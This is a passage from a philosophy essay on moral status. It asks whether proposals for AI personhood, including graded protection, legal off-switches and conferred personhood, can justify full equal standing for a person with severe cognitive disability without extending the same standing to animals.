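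The example of the artist is too weak to support their argument. She may not aim at happiness, but she would presumably mind if her paintings burned, and that is part of why the fire would be bad for her. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider a similar worry, that a machine would feel nothing about its own goods. They answer that it would be paternalistic to overrule an agent's own account of its good because of a contested theory about its inner life. But we can be paternalistic only towards someone whose life can go well or badly, and the sceptic doubts that this is true of the machine. They would say that political philosophy shouldn't try to settle that doubt, which is a reasonable position for a theory of citizenship but less satisfying as an account of what it is to matter for one's own sake.

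### Ranking persons by sentience

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue against the obvious way to exclude such machines, which is to add sentience to the list of requirements. They imagine machines with both powers that have worked alongside humans, kept every rule and helped to produce a surplus. When it is time to share the surplus, the humans announce that the machines will get nothing because they aren't sentient, and no argument the machines could offer would change this. The two philosophers say that such terms aren't terms of cooperation.

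A sentience requirement also needs a threshold. If any amount of sentience is enough, a machine with both powers would go from the status of a chair to that of a citizen as soon as an upgrade made it as dimly sentient as a shrimp. If human-level sentience is required, the same machine would have no more claim to citizenship than a rock, even if it could suffer as much as a dolphin.

Standing could instead rise gradually with sentience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say this would amount to a "caste system". Humans might differ in sentience too, and a woman who felt pleasure and pain only faintly would then rank below her neighbours, a result they call "ghastly". They also think it would insult people to test their inner lives before recognising them as citizens. Ian Carter gives a similar reason for not inspecting one another's capacities.

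They don't believe that any present system has the two powers. Language models can discuss theories of justice well enough to pass a graduate exam, but their behavior is too inconsistent. They say it is still fanciful to think that one could pursue a conception of the good over anything like a human lifetime. They doubt that the neural network inside these systems could ever have the powers on its own, because a person needs lasting memory and commitments. They also don't expect the powers to emerge by accident, and think somebody would probably have to build them in deliberately.

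### People with intellectual disabilities in a footnote

In a footnote, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar discuss the position of people with severe intellectual disabilities. They report Rawls's answer that an undeveloped capacity is enough, which includes children. They add that he postponed the harder cases, and that others, especially Kittay and Nussbaum, have found this unsatisfactory.

In another footnote, they concede that Rawls's threshold has hard cases, but say we can at least understand why it excludes the people it does, because someone below it can't participate as a citizen in a cooperative society. That is true, but the exclusion could still be wrong even if we understand the reason for it.

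Some of the paper's arguments, if they work, also count against making Rawls's two powers a *requirement*, though a paper about machines doesn't have to solve every problem in Rawls. Most people would find it ghastly to rank someone lower because she feels less, and many would say the same about ranking Ruth lower because she reasons less. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also point to the long history of denying that some groups are really capable of reason, and that history includes people with intellectual disabilities.

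The complaint about castes is harder to reverse. A society that gave full membership to typical adults and suitable machines, but owed Ruth only compassion, would have two ranks ordered by reason. One could reply that a caste system ranks people who all have what matters, and that Ruth lacks it. But someone who ranks by sentience could say the same about the machine, so the reply works only if we already agree that the two powers are what matters.

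To secure Ruth's standing, the two philosophers would first have to stop treating the powers as necessary for membership. This wouldn't weaken their case for admitting machines, which depends only on the powers being sufficient. They would then need a second basis for membership that includes Ruth and gives her the same standing as everyone else. Saying that her interests count isn't enough. They mention a proposal by Paez and Magaña to weigh the claims of all sentient beings in political justification, but they read it as including those beings as patients, whose interests matter, and not as persons.

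The second basis would also have to be "political" in Rawls's sense, so that people with very different beliefs could accept it. Being human is a promising candidate, because a Christian, a Kantian and an atheist could each accept, for their own reasons, that every human born into a society is a full member of it. Singer and McMahan would object, and the rescue studies suggest that ordinary people agree on human equality less than they seem to. Even wide agreement would justify treating Ruth as an equal citizen but would not explain why she is one.

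Alternatively, they could keep the requirement and let someone exercise the powers on Ruth's behalf, as Francis and Silvers suggest with their mental prosthesis. An AI system might one day do part of this job. After years of recording what calms Ruth and what she turns away from, it might predict her preferences better than a new carer could. But if the machine did all the reasoning, the powers would belong to it rather than to Ruth. A fluent machine could also easily attribute its own words to her, as sincere facilitators did, so we would want to test it as strictly as researchers tested them.

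### Protection by degrees of evidence

Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, takes nearly the opposite approach and makes protection depend on evidence of consciousness. The evidence falls under five headings: conscious experience, feelings that are good or bad, awareness of one's own mind, a sense of oneself as continuing over time, and agency. Stronger evidence brings further duties. For instance, a company would have to monitor a system's welfare if there were credible signs that it had bad feelings, and the system would be protected from deletion or memory erasure if there were strong signs of a continuing self.

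This scheme is graded in both senses distinguished at the start. Thresholds determine which duties apply, and the strength of the evidence determines how much weight those duties carry. But the degrees partly measure our uncertainty, so two systems could receive different protection because we know more about one of them. That inequality is much less troubling than one based on a difference in worth.

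Mikeda designed the framework for machines, so applying it to people is an inference. Ruth would get strong protection from pain, but the specific protection against being killed requires evidence of a continuing self, which she may not be able to give. This is close to Singer's distinction between causing pain and killing.

Ruth's overall position depends on how one combines the five headings, and Mikeda offers two methods. The first treats them as successive levels, starting with experience, then awareness of one's own mind, then the rest, and a being must reach each level before the next. If Ruth is conscious but unaware of her own mind, she stays at the lowest level that carries any special duties, where others have only to keep records and avoid gratuitous harm. Under this method, only beings aware of their own processing really feel pleasure and pain. Anyone who has comforted Ruth after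 a fall would take that as a reason to doubt the method.

The second method counts the evidence, and strong evidence under any one heading is enough for the highest stage. Ruth reaches that stage because she is clearly conscious, and a pig does for the same reason. A machine with no sign of feeling could also reach it if the evidence of its agency were strong enough. This is hard to reconcile with Mikeda's statement elsewhere that nothing else matters morally without conscious experience.

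### Separate entrances for humans and machines

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, ask whether the law could require an off-switch in AI systems that had fundamental rights. They think it could. They also list six things a machine might need to count as a natural person, the legal category humans belong to. These are reasoning, autonomy, an identity that persists over time, sentience or consciousness, a robust inclination to act morally, and the ability to make and keep promises. They don't insist on any particular item, and they judge that today's language models don't qualify as natural persons.

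Humans do not have to meet these criteria. On their account, a state that registers a birth recognises a personhood that already exists, and for humans, being a person consists in being human. So Ruth is as much a person as anyone else. They set aside disputed cases such as fetuses and brain-dead humans. They also reject the idea that only humans can have rights, which they consider speciesist. The two positions are consistent because believing that all humans have rights does not require believing that only humans do.

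Alexander and Simon say that for AI persons the criteria, especially persistent identity, are the *grounds* of the right to go on existing as well as signs that someone has it. Ruth can't make promises, so her right to life must have a different ground, namely that she is human. A machine with exactly her abilities and feelings would fail the test for machines, even though she passes the test for humans. Someone who has condemned speciesism needs to explain that difference, and would have to use one of the replies already discussed.

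The next table shows where four beings would stand. These placements are inferences based on the assumptions that Ruth and the pig can feel but aren't aware of their own minds, and that both machines reason well, remember their past and reliably keep their commitments.

| Proposal | Ruth | Pig | Machine with no sign of feeling | Machine that feels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howells-Whitaker and Lazar | Not a full member without a further argument | Owed humane treatment | Full member | Full member |
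| Mikeda, headings as floors | Low stage | Low stage | No special stage | Highest stage |
| Mikeda, counting | Highest stage | Highest stage | Highest stage, on a literal count | Highest stage |
| Alexander and Simon | Person, because human | Protected, but not a person | Depends on whether sentience is required | Person |

Only the last row places Ruth above the pig, and it does so by making an exception for humans. The trade-off is the same as before, since adding AI systems to the comparison doesn't reveal a new capacity that Ruth has and the pig lacks.

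Alexander and Simon make two further points that help Ruth more than their criteria do. They note that courts already give some people additional rights because they are vulnerable. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, held that a blind student was entitled to reasonable accommodations at school. Alexander and Simon also suggest that humans in general might receive extra protection in conflicts with AI persons. On this model, having less capacity can give someone stronger claims while everyone's basic status stays the same.

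They also distinguish switching a machine off from destroying it. If its stored state survives, it can later carry on as though nothing had happened, so they treat a pause as a restriction of liberty rather than a threat to its existence. Humans can't be paused this way. If a burning building contained Ruth and a machine with a safe copy elsewhere, a rescuer could save Ruth first because only she would be lost for good, without having to decide which of them had the higher status. This reason wouldn't apply if the machine had no copy.

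### Personhood as something society confers

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons. They think it is a mistake to look for the property that makes someone a person, and they propose conferring the rights and responsibilities separately. Maritime law lets a court arrest and sell a ship, because its owners may be abroad and impossible to sue. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people. No one had to believe that the ship or the river was conscious. A society could likewise make an ownerless AI system answerable for damage without giving it a vote.

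At first this seems to favor Ruth. If a river can have rights although it can't consent to anything, rationality can't be a condition of having rights. Ruth can have all the protections and hardly any responsibilities, much as infants do now. Leibo and colleagues observe that modern Western societies give the most important rights to every human.

But these societies didn't always do so, and this account gives the practice no basis beyond itself. An entity becomes a person for a community when its members treat it as one. If they stopped treating Ruth that way, she would stop being a person for them, and they would not be mistaken about her. Vehmas and Curtis's human community relation had the same weakness. Leibo and colleagues can reply that we may always criticise one norm by appealing to others. But they also hold that any theory on which most people are irrational or immoral is untenable.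 Ruth's protection would then depend largely on whether most people in her country believed in her equality.

The ship and the river also show that legal personhood is very different from moral status as this debate uses the term. The law can treat a ship as a person even though selling the ship does not wrong it.

### Typical adults as the less capable beings

A machine might feel far more than we do, unlike the capable machines discussed so far, which feel little or nothing. In the ventilator example, the typical adult had an interest in living worth 320. Suppose a machine with an interest worth 3,200 needs the same emergency power supply. If the size of the loss decides, the power goes to the machine rather than to the typical adult, or even to nine such adults, whose interests add up to 2,880.

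Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that if we ranked persons by sentience, a machine more sentient than us would rank above us. As the invented figures illustrate, we could lose out even if everyone had equal status, if we compared what each party stood to lose.

Most adults would object to being sacrificed on these grounds. They could say that a strong enough right against being killed doesn't weaken when another being has more to lose, or that everyone above a threshold is equal. The threshold is more attractive here than in the debate about animals, where it mainly kept people of ordinary intelligence from ranking below Einstein, who posed little danger to them. Here it could protect nearly all of us from being sacrificed for machines. But Ruth still falls below the threshold, so typical adults who relied on it would be claiming a protection that they deny to her.

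That is consistent, since the threshold may be special, but it should make us more suspicious of where we draw it. A machine could propose a higher threshold, defined by some ability that no human has, with weaker and variable protections below it. We would want to know why that ability mattered so much, just as Ruth's defenders have been asking why the abilities that define our threshold do.

Power raises a similar problem. Rawls assumed that people cooperate on fair terms partly because they are roughly equal in power and need one another. Artificial persons might copy themselves, survive indefinitely and need little that we produce. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Aristotle's remark that gods have no need to live in a city, and wonder whether such machines would have any reason to make an agreement with us. If not, typical adults would be in the position Narveson's theory gives animals,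 with nothing to offer or threaten. Anyone who thinks we would still have moral claims can't deny Ruth's on the grounds that she has nothing to bargain with.

### What a machine could make of the replies

None of the four works just discussed sets out to test whether the replies in defence of human equality hold when the higher-capacity being is a machine, so what follows is inference.

Kinship does worst here, because Scanlon's tie of birth gives a machine no more direct reason to treat Ruth as an equal than it gave the Martian. Unlike Martians, machines exist, and a hospital might ask one to advise on who gets a ventilator. Like the Martian, the machine could respect our attachment to her, or its makers could train it to treat all humans alike. Good training might be enough to keep her safe, but it would not show that we had given the machine a good reason to treat her as an equal.

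If being trained on human writing gives a machine a tie to us, perhaps even a debt, it would owe that debt to the people who wrote the texts or built the machine, and Ruth did neither.

Relationships are a weak basis for Ruth's moral status for another reason, which is that machines may be better at attracting them than she is. Leibo and colleagues describe companion systems that remember birthdays and keep a stable personality. Some users who consider themselves in a relationship with one feel its withdrawal as a death. The researchers also imagine a family consulting an AI system trained on a late grandmother's diaries and messages, until her great-grandchildren regard it as an ancestor. Such a system might have a recognised place in a family, with people who care for it and would mourn it, whereas Ruth has paid carers who come and go.

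The objection about pets is stronger here because AI systems, unlike dogs, have designers. Leibo and colleagues warn that designers can deliberately encourage attachment, for example by giving a machine an apparent need to rest. If being loved conferred moral status, a company could give its product moral status by making people more attached to it. Kittay's answer about dogs relied on existing social practices, but the grandmother example describes a practice that could change within a few generations.

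Tannenbaum and Jaworska's account also has the odd implication that a half-trained AI system could have a better claim than Ruth to be learning to be a person. Developers who try to give a machine good values and a stable character are doing something like rearing a person, and they might one day reasonably expect to succeed. Tannenbaum and Jaworska could deny the implication if becoming a person wouldn't help the machine flourish, but we know very little about what flourishing would be for a machine.

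Views about rational kinds are hard to apply to a machine because we don't know which kind it belongs to. The kind could be the underlying model, the version now running, a character that the model plays, or AI systems in general. Alexander and Simon point out that one model can have billions of short-lived instances, which makes it hard to say which thing might be a person. If the kind is AI systems in general, which includes spam filters, then being rational is hardly normal for it.

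Suppose we settle on the model. A company builds an artificial person and then makes a cheap, cut-down version that feels a little but can't reason. If belonging to a rational kind is enough, the cut-down version has full moral status. If it isn't, defenders must explain why Ruth's kind raises her status when the cheap version's kind doesn't raise its own. They might say that living things have a nature while machines have only the purposes their makers give them. That would help, but a machine's status could then depend on what the manufacturer wrote in the specification. (Asking what could have been doesn't help either, if the right software could turn an ordinary computer into a person.)

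Sentience is a better basis for moral status than any of these. It gives Ruth a claim on every machine that can understand what pain is, regardless of what the machine is made of or who made it. But it still gives a pig the same kind of claim.

### What clever machines might do to Ruth's standing

Capable machines may change how people treat those with cognitive disabilities, whatever the truth about moral status. Leibo and colleagues worry that accepting AI persons could dilute the special status of human beings. If machines can easily reproduce the qualities we associate with personhood, those qualities may come to seem less special, and so may the humans who have them. People with cognitive disabilities would have particular reason to worry if a society responded by valuing humans for how well they perform compared with machines.

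More hopefully, once machines reason better than almost everyone, people may stop thinking that reasoning is what makes a human life valuable. Calculators made us admire quick arithmetic less, but nobody concluded that calculators deserve respect or that people who are bad at sums deserve less. If the same happened with planning and argument, a professor and Ruth would both be far below the best machine, and the difference between their abilities might seem unimportant.

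Nobody knows which of these effects would be stronger. In the study described earlier, respondents split almost evenly between less capable humans and advanced aliens. This gives some support to the worry, though an alien isn't a machine and those respondents hadn't lived with either. A more informative study would follow people as they got used to working with capable AI systems and ask them at intervals whether a person with a radical cognitive disability matters as much as they do.

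The hopeful story also needs another basis for moral status to replace reasoning. If people decided that what matters in a human life is the ability to enjoy it, to feel fear and comfort, and to be fond of someone, Ruth would have a much stronger claim to moral status than she has on Rawls's account, but a great many pigs would have the same claim.
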